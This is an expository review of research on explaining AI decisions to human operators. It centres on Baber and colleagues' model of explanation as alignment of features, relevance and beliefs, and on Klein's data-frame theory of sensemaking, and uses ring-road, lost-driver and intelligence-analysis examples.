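# Situation models, relevance and belief alignment in explanations of AI decisions to human operators

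## What an explanation must do for someone acting on an AI's advice

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system recommends or does. People need these reasons most when they act on the advice and are responsible for the result, such as a controller in a traffic centre, a doctor reading a scan, or an analyst deciding which of several thousand bank transfers to examine more closely. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call these people operators.

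Most XAI research starts from the machine, studying which inputs affected an output and how to display them. Chris Baber, Emily McCormick and Ian Apperly, at the University of Birmingham, start from the exchange between an explainer (here the AI system) and an explainee (here the operator), who have to reach some agreement about the situation in front of them. On that view, even a fully accurate explanation can fail if it doesn't help them reach that agreement.

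### A correct explanation, misunderstood

Suppose a controller is watching a ring road in the evening. Traffic lights on the entry ramps let cars onto the road at a rate she can change. The AI system recommends a slower rate at ramp 9 and gives a one-line explanation, "density high, inflow high." Both readings are accurate, and the system based its recommendation on them. The controller reads the explanation, decides the system is wrong, and leaves the rate unchanged.

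This could have happened in several ways. Perhaps she had the chart for ramp 6 open, where the road was almost empty, and thought the line was a sensor fault. In that case, she and the system were attending to different features. A feature is any item of information in a situation that a person or a system can pick out. Pointing her to the right chart would be enough.

Perhaps she had the right chart and saw the same high inflow numbers, but they mattered to her for another reason. Cars waiting at ramp 9 back up past the gates of a hospital, so she sees a high inflow as good news because it means the queue is draining. The system's model gives weight to the same reading because a high inflow onto a dense road tends to come before a jam. Pointing out the reading would not help her, since she is already looking at it. She needs to know why the system gave it weight.

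Or the controller may have understood all of this and wanted to keep the ring road moving, but known that a football match had ended forty minutes earlier and that the last of the crowd was on its way home. She believes the surge will be over in five minutes, while the system forecasts that it will continue. They hold different beliefs about the situation (a machine's "belief" here means whatever estimate its model encodes) and will keep disagreeing until the match is mentioned, though the controller may well be right.

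In the system's log, each of the three misunderstandings appears only as a click on "reject". Such misunderstandings are realistic. *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) describes a similar road-traffic task in which people commonly overlooked that the computer's answer concerned a different ramp.

### The usual forms of explanation

The most common kind of explanation for AI advice highlights the features that counted most towards an output. LIME, a well-known method, does this for one case at a time by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one on similar cases. Trading-surveillance screens that mark the entries behind an alert also give this kind of explanation. Baber and colleagues object that such a screen gives the trader no way to question the beliefs that led to the alert.

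A system can also list its rules. For example, software that assesses loan applications may print each lending criterion with a pass or a fail beside it. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, explained a conclusion by printing the chain of rules that led to it.

Saliency maps mark the parts of an image, such as a patch of a retinal scan, that a method estimates to have influenced the output, much as highlighting does for tables. Users find them intuitive, according to *AI and System Developers*, a guide from Britain's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST). Baber and colleagues are warier, because a viewer cannot easily tell from the map why the marked parts mattered, or even whether the system used them.

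What-if examples, or counterfactuals, describe a change that would have altered the system's answer. For example, if the inflow at ramp 9 had been a fifth lower, the system would have recommended nothing.

A language model can write the explanation in ordinary prose and answer questions about it. But a fluent explanation may still give reasons that played no part in producing the advice.

A person shown a highlighted number or a coloured patch has to work out much of the explanation alone. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) noted that experiments on XAI tacitly require participants to explain the system to themselves. When an explanation fails in such a study, it may be partly because participants had no help with this work.

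### Where the vocabulary comes from

Baber and colleagues put their account together largely from borrowed terms, and the terms changed a little in the borrowing.

The term "situation model" comes from research on reading. In 1983, Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch argued that readers mentally represent what a text is about, as well as the text itself, and called the former a situation model. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) recounts that until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists thought understanding a text meant building and storing a representation of the text itself.

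A 1972 experiment shows why the idea of a situation model is needed. Bransford, Barclay and Franks had people listen to a sentence about three turtles resting on a floating log while a fish swam beneath them. Many of these people later wrongly recognised a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", the log. People who had heard that the turtles rested beside the log seldom made this mistake, although the same word was changed. The listeners had remembered the arrangement of turtles, log and fish but not the pronoun. When the turtles are on the log, a fish that swims beneath them also swims beneath the log, but when they are beside the log, it does not.

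People can form such a model by watching events, without any text, as van Dijk (2014) points out in *Discourse-Cognition-Society*, so the controller has one from her screens before the system recommends anything. He adds that speakers put only part of their model into words and leave the listener to fill in the rest, partly from shared knowledge and partly from the listener's own past. The words "Density high, inflow high" gave the controller only part of a model, and she supplied the rest. A listener can therefore end up with a model that the speaker never intended.

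How well people fill such gaps depends on what they know about the subject. In a study that Zwaan and Radvansky describe, children about nine years old who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54 per cent of the ideas in a text about a match, while children four grades above them who knew little about the game recalled 42 per cent.

For Baber and colleagues, a situation model is only the set of features that a person or system has picked out of a situation and treats as describing it. This definition fits a neural network as well as a human controller, without assuming that the network comprehends anything. It also leaves out much of what van Dijk cares about, such as who is taking part, what they are trying to do, and how the observer feels about the situation.

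In Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of relevance, an input (a sight, a remark, a memory) is relevant to somebody when it combines with what that person already knows to yield a conclusion worth having. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) gives the example of seeing one's train arrive. Seeing that it is half an hour late is more relevant than seeing that it is a minute late, because the longer delay may mean rearranging the whole day. An input is less relevant when it takes more effort to process. Suppose a guest who is allergic to chicken rings her host to ask what is for dinner. "Chicken" is a more relevant answer than "either chicken, or seven squared minus three is not 46", even though the two are logically equivalent, because the longer answer requires her to do arithmetic. For the same reason, a full printout of the rules behind a recommendation can be irrelevant to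 a busy operator even if every line is true.

Baber and colleagues keep this theory's idea that relevance depends on the person, but leave aside its weighing of effort. For them, relevance is the reason someone picked out a feature, and it varies with that person's goals and experience. So two competent controllers can need different explanations of the same chart.

"Common ground" is what the parties to a conversation know, believe or assume together. The concept came to Baber and colleagues through the psychologist Herbert Clark, who developed it after the philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced it into the analysis of everyday conversation in 1978. Two people can hold the same belief without it being common ground. In an example from the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS), Ken and Maggy agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to meet there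 at noon and also assume that the expectation is mutual. If each had merely planned to be there anyway, they would hold the same beliefs but would not have an appointment.

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people build common ground as they talk, a process it calls grounding. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats "have a car?", he confirms it, and she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that he had uttered the question but hadn't managed to ask her it until he confirmed it. People aim only for understanding that is good enough for the purpose at hand, but they look for positive signs of it, such as a nod or an answer that fits.

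A control-room display seldom collects such signs, and an operator can click "accept" with or without understanding. The operator also has little basis for assuming what the AI knows. Two paediatricians who have just met can each assume that the other knows a great deal of medicine, but the OECS entry points out that a chatbot belongs to no professional community from which anyone could infer its knowledge. Misjudging what the other party knows can lead to too little explanation, which leaves a gap, or too much. Mueller and colleagues warn that explaining what the explainee already understands may misleadingly suggest that the explainee has missed something.

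### Models of the situation and models of the machine

The terms "mental model" and "situation model" are easily confused. Philip Johnson-Laird's 1983 book introduced "mental model" to this literature, with roughly the meaning that van Dijk and Kintsch gave "situation model". In human factors, "mental model" more often means a person's fairly stable understanding of how a machine works, which is the sense used from here on. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise distinguishes situation models, which people must keep updating, from mental models, which are more general and change slowly.

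The controller's mental model covers how the ramp system works, including that it reads road sensors and has no list of football fixtures. Her situation model covers the current traffic, including that ramp 9 is filling up. She can be right about one and wrong about the other, but a good mental model helps when her forecast differs from the system's. If she knows that the system has no fixture list, she can guess why the forecasts differ.

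*Human-AI Teaming*, a National Academies report, treats explanation mainly as support for the operator's mental model. It defines an explanation as looking back at the reasoning behind an action, and uses the term "display transparency" for showing what the system is doing now. In fast-moving work, the report expects that operators will decide from the display and that explanations will mostly improve their understanding for the next occasion. This is in tension with Baber's view that an explanation concerns the situation at hand. Part of the difference may be the time available, since an intelligence analyst can spend an afternoon questioning a recommendation while a pilot has only seconds. The report itself allows that explanations can directly affect a decision when there is time to take them in.

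The concept of situation awareness is older than either debate. In 1988, Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The controller has it if she notices the inflow at ramp 9, understands that the road cannot absorb it, and foresees the jam. Endsley later found 47 studies, in fields including military aviation, in which situation awareness predicted performance. A person's situation awareness can be judged against the actual situation, in this case whether a jam is actually coming.

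Agreement has no such standard, so the controller and the system can agree completely about ramp 9 and both be wrong. Baber and colleagues use "alignment" to mean only that operator and system agree sufficiently on the features of a situation, their relevance, or what to believe about it. Most writing about AI uses the word for whether a system's goals and conduct fit human values or intentions. In Baber and colleagues' sense, a system whose goals are sound is still out of alignment with the controller whenever she has the wrong chart open.

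When a person and an AI system define relevance differently, either the system's criteria or the person's choices can change. In an article for CREST, Baber gives the example of a film recommender that suggests *Highlander 2*, and infers that its definition of relevance probably differs from the viewer's. The viewer can edit the criteria until the suggestions improve. A health advice system might instead nudge the person towards the choices it rates as best, which is acceptable only if its model of the best outcome is correct and the person agrees that it is.

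### The claim and the evidence for it

The central claim is that an explanation works for an operator only if the operator and the system attend to the same features, agree on why they matter, and hold compatible beliefs about the situation. This claim draws on psychologist Gary Klein's theory of how experts make sense of events. CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis*, a report from the same project, defines explanation as the process of establishing and maintaining common ground.

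The "only if" claim is strong, and Clark's modest standard suggests a way to soften it. The controller may need to agree with the system only about one ramp and one rate of flow. She may also do well without any explanation if she knows the system's reliability (the share of cases in which its advice is correct) and it is high enough. The claim is about what makes explanations useful and doesn't address how often operators need them.

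An explanation might work by getting the operator to accept the advice, helping her understand the road better, or improving her decisions. It can do one of these without the others. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations led people to rely too heavily on automation, and others in which this happened even though the explanation contained no meaningful new information. An explanation that fits everything the operator already believes might be especially good at getting her to accept bad advice. So a study that measures only acceptance, or only trust, cannot show whether belief alignment helps.

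Field studies of experts show how experienced people decide what counts as information. In laboratory tasks, researchers choose when the computer will be wrong and can see who notices, but the job is much simplified. In simulator studies, researchers can observe working professionals and vary whether the advice resembles what the professional would have done unaided. An experiment that holds the advice constant and changes only how well the explanation fits the reader's beliefs comes closest to isolating the effect of belief. Interviews and observation can recover what a click on "reject" doesn't record, such as the hospital gates or the football match, but they are poorly suited to showing whether a different explanation would have led to a better decision.

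## Field studies of experts: the data-frame theory of sensemaking

The claim that an operator and a system must share features, relevance and beliefs grew out of an older account of how people understand events without advice from a machine. Gary Klein and colleagues at his research firm, Klein Associates, built that account from studies of work such as firefighting, neonatal intensive care and naval command, where information arrives in pieces and some of it is misleading. They call the process sensemaking, a term they took from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, and use it to mean a deliberate effort to understand events, usually after a surprise.

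*Data-Frame Theory*, a page on Gary Klein's website, dates the theory to 2006, when Klein published it with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman. Most of the research came earlier, under a US Army contract that ran from June 2001 to June 2004. *FOCUS*, the final report to the US Army Research Institute (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), describes the studies behind the theory, including some results that do not fit it well.

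### Anchors and frames

A frame is the story, map, script or plan into which a person fits pieces of information. Sensemaking starts from one or two striking pieces, which Klein's team call anchors. The anchors bring a frame to mind, which then affects what the person looks for, what they notice and how they interpret it. People use three or four anchors at most to arrive at a frame, so what they happen to see first can have a large effect.

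This differs from a simpler picture in which people first take in the facts and then interpret them. On Klein's account nobody takes in the bare facts, because there is always far more to see than anyone can attend to, and the frame does the selecting. Attfield, Fields and Baber, in *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, repeat one of Klein's examples. A fire commander, an arson investigator and an insurance investigator look at the same burning house. The commander wants to know how intense the fire is and whether it endangers the crew. The arson investigator studies the colour of the smoke for signs of an accelerant, and the insurance investigator works out which parts of the house could be saved. (Baber and colleagues later restated such differences in terms of features and relevance.)

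In a complex, open situation, people put together a frame from fragments, such as a rule of thumb or a link between one cause and one effect, as they need them. Sieck and colleagues found it unrealistic to expect a complete model, even from an expert.

Sensemaking stops when data and frame fit each other, according to *Klein et al*, Andy Matuschak's notes on a 2007 chapter in which Klein and three co-authors set out the theory. At that point, no important data remain unexplained and no important part of the frame remains unclear. But data and frame can fit each other well and both be wrong about the world, so a person can stop looking too early without feeling any doubt.

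### A lost driver

Suppose a man is driving to a friend's house in a town he has visited once. He remembers crossing a river, turning left at a church and then passing a petrol station. He crosses a bridge, sees a church and turns left. The bridge and the church are his anchors, and the remembered route is his frame. He watches for a petrol station and ignores the street names, which he would have read carefully if he had not known the way.

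Sieck and colleagues distinguish six things he might do next, in no fixed order. While the drive goes as he expects, he elaborates the frame. For example, he passes a school and adds it to his map somewhere between the church and the petrol station.

Then the road begins to climb. He remembers a flat road, and the petrol station should have appeared by now. The frame gave him expectations that have failed, so he starts to question it.

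The driver may instead preserve his frame, his idea of where he is. He decides that he must have forgotten the hill, and when he passes a boarded-up lot he concludes that the petrol station has closed. Klein's team call this "bending the map". Each landmark he misreads makes the next mistake easier. Reinterpreting the landmarks can seem sensible at the time, because petrol stations do close and a driver who gave up his route at every discrepancy would never arrive.

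If the doubts persist, he may compare frames. Perhaps he turned at the wrong church or crossed the wrong bridge. With both possibilities in mind, he knows what to look for. If he only turned too early, the correct road should run parallel to this one on his right, so he takes the next right turn to check.

He finds no such road, so no frame fits any more and he has to seek one. He forgets about the petrol station and looks for anything that could show where he is, such as a railway line or a district name over a shop.

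Finally, he sees a sign to the hospital, which he knows is across town from his friend's house, and concludes that he must have crossed the wrong bridge. This reframing changes how he interprets his earlier observations. The hill he had explained away now makes sense, and the boarded-up lot is only a boarded-up lot. His goal is now to get back to the river.

Klein's team worked partly from real cases like this. Researchers at the firm described 14 times they had got lost while driving, including how they went wrong, how they noticed and how they found their way again. Such accounts are a good source of ideas about how understanding breaks down, but these came from volunteers at the firm that was developing the theory, and they can't show how often people bend the map.

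### Experts and novices reading the same reports

The first-year study had 12 participants, six experts and six novices, all specialists in information operations, the military work of influencing what people in an area believe and do. Each scenario had 11 to 17 situation reports drawn from real peacekeeping incidents in Bosnia. Participants read the reports one at a time and commented on what was going on. In one scenario, an unsolved sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, and refugees who moved to another camp took the disease with them. The researchers mixed in other storylines and messages that belonged to no storyline.

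Experts and novices both looked for connections between messages, including the irrelevant ones, and used the same strategies, such as inferring a cause from its effects. The experts found more connections. Novices were less sure which messages were relevant and more likely to dismiss an important one as noise. They also tended to accept reports as accurate, while experts more often questioned the quality of the information. The experts kept thinking about what they could do, while the novices treated the events as a puzzle to solve.

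Sieck and colleagues concluded that experts and novices reason in the same way, but experts have a larger stock of frames and so can fit more of the incoming messages into one. They inferred that teaching novices to think like experts would help little, since novices were already trying to make the right kinds of connection. If this is correct, an operator who ignores a valid alert from an AI system may be reasoning well but lack the frame in which the alert would matter.

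The evidence that the groups reasoned in the same way is thin, however. Each group had only six people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The two coders who sorted the comments had also devised the categories.

In the second year, the researchers interviewed seven experienced information-operations staff about incidents that had been hard to understand. They mainly used one of Klein's methods, in which the person chooses a difficult case and the interviewer lays it out on a timeline, goes through it repeatedly in more detail, and ends with what-if questions. They added incidents from a week-long command exercise and from older studies of fire commanders, neonatal nurses, naval crews and infantry leaders. Over that year the theory went from four parts to the six activities. The researchers reported that the six covered all the sensemaking they had seen, but this is only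 limited support for the theory because they had revised the list to fit the same incidents.

### Putting the theory to the test

In the first of the third year's more independent checks, raters who did not know the hypotheses re-examined first-year data from 11 participants, five of them experts. The raters could distinguish only three of the six activities from the comments. Elaborating a frame made up 61 per cent of the novices' sensemaking comments and 64 per cent of the experts', questioning a frame 37 and 32 per cent, and comparing frames 2 and 5 per cent. These differences were well within what chance would produce. The proportions are therefore consistent with the first-year conclusion, but they do not cover preserving a frame, which is where many serious mistakes occur according to the theory.

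To Sieck and colleagues, the most striking difference was that experts tended to work out what was happening before they proposed any action, while novices mixed the two. Even for this difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

The team then gave two new scenarios to 60 people. Twenty were members of the public, 23 had nearly finished training in information operations but had no field experience, and 17 had worked in the field. Colleagues had named four of the 17 as the best available experts, though several participants said the field was too new to have experts.

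The first scenario described a provincial governor in Afghanistan who supported the government and had no known ties to enemies of the United States. According to official reports, however, he had been in their company more than once. He had also left town for two or three weeks and given an evasive answer to a question about his contacts. Participants said how well they thought they understood the situation and then thought aloud about it.

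| What participants did, as Sieck and colleagues report it | Public | Trained, no field experience | Field experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered that the governor might be pro-US | 50% | 17% | 47% |
| Questioned the evidence against the governor | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| Said that judgement should wait for more information | 30% | 57% | 59% |
| Mentioned Afghan culture as a consideration | 5% | 22% | 53% |

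The clearest result, on culture, fits the idea that experience adds frames. An officer who has worked abroad may have other ways to interpret a meeting with an enemy. The first row shows a stranger result, that trained people without field experience considered the friendly interpretation less often than the public did. Training may have supplied one frame and made another harder to think of. But scoring these answers took a good deal of judgement. The two raters initially agreed only 56 per cent of the time on whether someone had suspended judgement, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

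In the real incident, the governor had been trying to improve his relations with every faction in the area. Only three of the 60 participants suggested anything like this. The officer who first told the story had taken about two months to accept it.

The second scenario, also from an interview, took place in Kosovo, where American troops escorted a bus that took Serb college students to their classes. When the troops reduced the escort from two armoured vehicles to one, ridership fell from 60–80 students a day to 50–60. When they replaced the last vehicle with a lightly armed guard on the bus, it fell to 10. The Americans had shown the students surveillance video and put up posters to reassure them, but most of the students lived at home, and their mothers would not let them go. The Americans had assumed that college students make such decisions for themselves. Within that frame, the mothers'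 views did not count as data, so the Americans never thought of asking the parents.

Most participants, whatever their experience, saw that the fall in ridership was the main problem. The raters checked whether participants asked two simple questions: why the students had stopped riding, and whether someone else was making the decision. Five of the 17 people with field experience asked the first question, compared with three of the other 43, and the counts were the same for the second question. Two of the four named experts asked each question. Only three people in the experiment suggested that the family might be involved, and those with field experience were no more likely to do so.

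These results complicate the first-year finding. Asking why an anomaly occurred looks like a better way of reasoning, and Sieck and colleagues accepted that experts do this more often. The question about who decides is harder to classify. Identifying the decision-makers is a standard concern in information operations, so the question could belong to the experts' stock of frames. Experienced participants tended to be more confident in all three experiments, although the difference was not always statistically reliable, and at least on the bus problem they were no better at finding the answer.

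These studies give some support to the view that people with different experience pick out different things from the same material. Nobody in them received advice from a machine or any explanation, so they do not show that this difference makes explanations fail, or that an explanation would work better if it suited the listener's frame.

### Abduction, and whether people compare explanations

Long before the data-frame theory, the American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce used the term "abduction" for reasoning from a surprising fact to something that would explain it. A common modern version starts with a collection of facts, D. If hypothesis H would explain D if it were true, and no other hypothesis explains D as well, then H is probably true.

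Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, argue that Peirce had a less tidy process in mind, in which a person notices something surprising, thinks of possible explanations, judges their plausibility, settles on one and keeps testing it. Nearly all of this has a counterpart in Klein's theory. In their view, the main difference is that Peirce's account reads as a sequence, while Klein's is a loop. In the formula above, D stays fixed while hypotheses are compared, but when the lost driver changed his mind about the bridge, the facts that needed explaining changed too.

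The formula also requires comparing a hypothesis with its rivals, which is optional in Klein's theory. Experts often recognise a situation at once and consider no alternative. In the Army data, comparison accounted for no more than 5 per cent of sensemaking comments in either group, which suggests that it is rare more generally. In the governor scenario, about a third of participants stated no hypothesis at all. Computational difficulty is another reason to expect shortcuts. Hoffman and colleagues cite a proof that finding a plausible, economical and complete explanation is, in general, an intractable problem.

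### Five amendments

Attfield and two colleagues, including Chris Baber, accept the data-frame theory but think it leaves too much out. Their proposed changes bring it closer to describing situations that involve several people and machines.

In the data-frame theory, "frame" can mean either general knowledge or a belief about the case at hand. In a training exercise, military signals analysts used a printed table listing types of radio, their frequencies and the level of command that used each. When a report of an intercepted message arrived, the analyst crossed out every radio that could not have sent it. The full table contained general beliefs, and the entries left after the crossing-out represented a belief about one enemy unit. Two people can agree on the table and disagree about the unit, or the reverse, so an explanation that resolves one disagreement may not resolve the other.

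Klein's examples also tend to involve one frame at a time, whereas complicated judgements involve several at once. When researchers asked people to identify the influential authors in an academic field, the participants first judged which papers were influential, using signs such as citation counts, and then judged the authors by their papers. If they were wrong about what makes a paper influential, that error would carry over into their judgement of the authors.

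Values are the third addition. In an intelligence exercise about drug smuggling, an analyst trying to trace the money and one trying to interrupt the smuggling routes will want different data and will count different things as an answer. Klein's example of the burning house implies something similar, but Attfield and colleagues want the theory to include values and goals explicitly, because they determine what kind of understanding is worth having.

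They also doubt that sensemaking always produces a statement. A crime scene examiner dusting a wine bottle for fingerprints twirls the brush with one hand and turns the bottle with the other so that torchlight catches the marks. The examiner adjusts each movement to what the last one revealed, and might struggle to explain these adjustments in words. Skilled operators may likewise be unable to tell a system or a researcher why the system's advice looks wrong.

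Finally, sensemaking may be shared among several people. In the signals exercise, radio operators intercepted messages, a direction finder located their sources, an analyst identified the units and a supervisor received the summary. Priorities were then passed back down the line and changed what the radio operators listened for. Sensemaking can also involve objects. When a crime scene examiner fills in a standard report form, Attfield and colleagues regard the form as the frame, and writing on it as elaborating the frame.

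The amendments are based mostly on the authors' own case studies. These are good evidence that the original theory omits things that matter at work, but they do not test whether the enlarged theory makes better predictions. The enlarged theory is also harder to prove wrong because it has more parts.

### Weick's social account

Klein's team took the term "sensemaking" from Weick, who was interested in organisations. His version is more social than theirs and less concerned with getting the answer right. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies Weick's version to AI explanations. It derives a claim about how people would respond to an explanation from each of his seven properties of sensemaking.

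Some of Weick's claims are close to Klein's. Weick held that people build a larger picture from a few cues, much as they do from anchors in Klein's theory, and that they look for a plausible story more than an accurate one. Kaur and colleagues illustrate the second point with a system that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps for the system highlight parts of the lungs, but also marks that reflect how the X-ray was taken and have nothing to do with the disease. A radiologist might notice these marks, suppose that the patient had coughed during the scan, and accept the result, which in Klein's terms is preserving a frame.

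Other claims concern matters that Klein's theory barely mentions, such as identity. Kaur and colleagues imagine a doctor whose posts about rare vaccine side effects have been removed by a social media platform's AI system. The doctor is offered several reasons for the removal and settles on the graphic content of the images, because that reason lets her keep seeing herself as a responsible doctor. Further claims involve the audience people expect to answer to, the order in which they see explanations, and the emotion that remains after an interruption. Kaur and colleagues also propose that an explanation does harm when it arrives before people have had a chance to think about the prediction for themselves.

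The paper does not test these research proposals. Its examples are invented scenes based on press reports and earlier studies, and Kaur and colleagues warn against reading them as proof that a given property caused the outcome. They also suggest designs borrowed from organisations that rarely have catastrophes, such as air traffic control. A diagnostic system could show the doctor similar patients who turned out to have a different disease, or list the features that counted least towards its answer. It could also ask each member of a care team to review the diagnosis alone before they discuss it. These designs would all push people to question and compare frames.

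### From field studies to explainable AI

Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) suggested in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* that the theory might be useful for intelligent systems. More than a decade later, Klein, Hoffman and Shane Mueller brought the theory to their work together on DARPA's explainable AI programme.

In their review for the programme, Mueller and colleagues included the data-frame model as one of four psychological models of explanation, noting that AI researchers have historically treated diagrams of this kind as first drafts of a system's architecture. They were modest about all four. Psychology, they wrote, has no comprehensive theory of explanation that makes strong predictions, only a collection of hypotheses. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller also described a "plausibility cycle" for people working out how an AI system operates. Something surprises the user, who builds a story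 to account for it, notices gaps in the story, tries to fill them and then tests the result. (Klein separately studied how people explain things to one another.)

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that explaining is an activity, often one in which both sides ask questions, so no sentence, picture or display is an explanation in itself. They criticised most explainable AI systems for justifying single outputs without helping users explore when the system works well or badly. They recommended giving users tools to find this out and ways to share what they discover.

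Researchers outside Klein's group have since taken up the idea. Gagnon, DeRegt and Lapointe reviewed 114 papers on explainable AI in *Clarity in Complexity* (2025) and likewise concluded that explainability emerges from repeated exchanges between user and system. Their framework synthesizes the literature, so it adds no new evidence that such exchanges improve decisions.

The Army report had already warned designers of tools for intelligence analysts that software cannot pass a frame directly to its user. Even a well-made summary or chart is only more data, which analysts will interpret through the frames they already have.

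## Theory: explanation as agreement on features and their relevance

If software cannot pass a frame to its user, an explanation has to work in some other way, and the Birmingham group proposes that it works through agreement. Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2021) developed this idea for intelligence analysts in *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, with funding partly from the UK's security and intelligence agencies. Their 2022 paper presents it as a compact process model of who has to agree with whom about what. Baber and colleagues wanted to identify the minimum requirements for an explanation, and they argue that few AI systems meet them.

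### Situations, situation models and relevance

The process model begins with a situation, S, which is a set of features. The explainer (X₁) and the explainee (X₂) each use a definition of relevance (Rx₁ or Rx₂) to select some of these features. The selected features form each one's situation model (Sx₁ or Sx₂).

Relevance can occur at any of four levels. Suppose a bank analyst picks out some transfers for a closer look. Her reason may be a single feature (F), such as an unusually large amount. It may be a cluster (C) of features that tend to occur together, such as a new account, several payments in one day, and amounts just under the reporting threshold. It may be a belief (B) about why those features occur together, such as that the customer is splitting one large payment to avoid the report, which also lets her predict more small payments. Or it may be a policy (P) that links all this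 to an action, such as holding any payment that fits the pattern. According to CREST's summary, the 2021 report includes only clusters, beliefs and policies. The later paper also allows relevance to rest on one or two features alone.

Much of this is the data-frame theory, with features in place of Klein's data and relevance in place of the frame. Baber and colleagues changed the terms because "data" and "frame" already have special meanings in AI, where a frame, for example, is a format for storing knowledge.

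The new terms don't mean quite the same as the old ones. A frame includes expectations, which is how the lost driver noticed that a petrol station was missing. A situation model contains only features that somebody has selected, so it can include an absence only if somebody's beliefs led them to expect the missing thing. An explanation that lists only the features present will leave out anything that mattered because it was absent.

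### The conditions for an explanation

An explanation (E) joins a situation model to a definition of relevance, and it may lead to an action (A). For it to work, the two parties' situation models and definitions of relevance must overlap. Baber and colleagues describe all these relations as partial, provisional and approximate. Neither party's model matches the situation exactly, the two models need not be identical, and one new reading can undo an earlier agreement. The parties therefore have to keep checking whether they still agree, as people do in Klein's theory.

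The explainer tries to align the explainee's judgments of relevance with some or all of the explainer's own, and a small overlap may be enough. An explanation does not always have to lead to an action. A trainee may want an explanation so they can learn the criteria for a decision, while a working analyst wants to apply the recommendation as a policy.

The analyst may then have to summarize the situation for a manager who never saw the evidence. Baber and colleagues call this summary a second-order situation model. The manager can consider only the features the analyst passed on, and will struggle to make sense of them without knowing why she chose them. CREST likewise calls for common ground among people who communicate through an AI system, as well as between each of them and the system.

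### Aligning and challenging

The two parties can disagree about the situation model or about which features are relevant. In either case, one party can try to bring about agreement and the other can resist, which gives four possible moves.

| | Align | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Situation model | The explainer draws attention to particular features. | The explainee disputes those features and asks which situation model the explainer is using. |
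| Relevance | The explainer gives the rationale for the situation model. | The explainee offers another definition of relevance, or asks what would follow if some feature were present or absent. |

In the ring-road example, pointing the controller to the chart for ramp 9 is an aligning move on the situation model. If she has the right chart but takes high inflow as a good sign, the system has to give its rationale. Her mention of the football match is a challenge, which is the move her display has no button for.

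In the table, the explainer makes every aligning move, although Baber and colleagues describe explanation as reciprocal. A controller who tells the system about the football match briefly becomes the explainer. The process model allows for this in principle, but a system that cannot take in a new feature and update its forecast will be a poor explainee.

All four moves also require someone to put a situation model or a definition of relevance into words, which Baber and colleagues call surfacing it. People are often bad at this because much of what an expert knows is tacit, so they question each other until the reasons are stated. Baber and colleagues think that AI systems, especially deep neural networks, cannot introspect on their own processes, which makes the lack of such questioning more serious.

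### A yacht, a van and some boxes

Baber and colleagues illustrate the moves with evidence from an exercise for intelligence analysts. In it, boxes travel by yacht and by van, and their contents are variously described as "machine parts", "electricals" and white powder in shoeboxes. The evidence also includes place names, among them Roscoff in Brittany, Exmouth on the south coast of England, and the Angel Warehouse.

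Suppose one analyst wants to explain to another how these items connect. She begins with the features. If her colleague has missed the word "boxes" in one of the documents, she can point to it. They also have to agree that the warehouse is in Leeds, that Leeds counts as "up North", that a road connects Leeds with Exmouth, and that there is sea between Exmouth and Roscoff. Once they agree, both can see a possible route, across the Channel by yacht and then north by van.

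Her colleague may now accept every feature and still see three unrelated cargoes. She believes there is one cargo, white powder, and that somebody wrote "machine parts" and "electricals" to mislead. She can try to change his definition of relevance by pointing out how vaguely the contents are described, and hope he draws the same conclusion. Or she can try to persuade him to act, either by requesting forensic reports on the boxes the police have recovered or by searching other interviews for mentions of boxes.

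The notation does not show that two people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about the belief behind it. In the example, a colleague who thinks the boxes hold electrical goods has just as much reason to want the forensic report, because he expects it to prove him right. If so, an explanation can lead to a good action without compatible beliefs, at least when the action is to gather more evidence. This does not apply in a courtroom, which Baber and colleagues give as a case where the parties may never align. There the explainer has to reconstruct the situation in enough detail for a judge and jury to appreciate both the features and their relevance, and a juror who does not accept that the boxes held powder cannot order another test.

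The geography is also hard to fit into the model, because the fact that Leeds is in the north of England is neither a feature of the documents nor a reason for selecting any of them. In a plainer account of the same project, Baber treats background knowledge as a separate element, alongside relevance and perception of the situation, but the 2022 notation has no symbol for it. This matters for AI systems because people and machines often differ most in background knowledge, and a designer cannot record that difference in the notation.

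### Accounts in which the user can only accept

Baber and colleagues contrast their model with two others. They quote Andreas Holzinger and two co-authors (2020), who define explainability as highlighting the parts of a machine's representations that contributed to its accuracy in training or to a specific prediction. On this view, an explanation is a recommendation with the relevant features attached. Baber and colleagues object that this assumes a "ground truth", a correct description of the situation that person and machine can access equally, so the person only has to receive it. They see the same pattern in the covering-law model of the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948), which explains an event by its antecedent causes. In the exercise with the boxes, nobody has the ground truth, and reading out the evidence would not show a colleague why these documents matter more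 than the rest.

The objection may be slightly unfair to Holzinger, whose paper proposes a scale for measuring the quality of explanations and so gives at least some weight to users' needs. But rating an explanation is very different from disputing it.

Pat Langley's account (2019) comes from research on planning. His explaining agent has knowledge that defines the possible solutions, criteria for evaluating them, and a record of its search that includes the solutions it found. When asked why one solution ranks above others, it explains why that solution is preferable. For example, a route planner might have a map and a rule that faster journeys are better. When a driver asks why it avoided the coast road, it replies that the motorway is eleven minutes faster.

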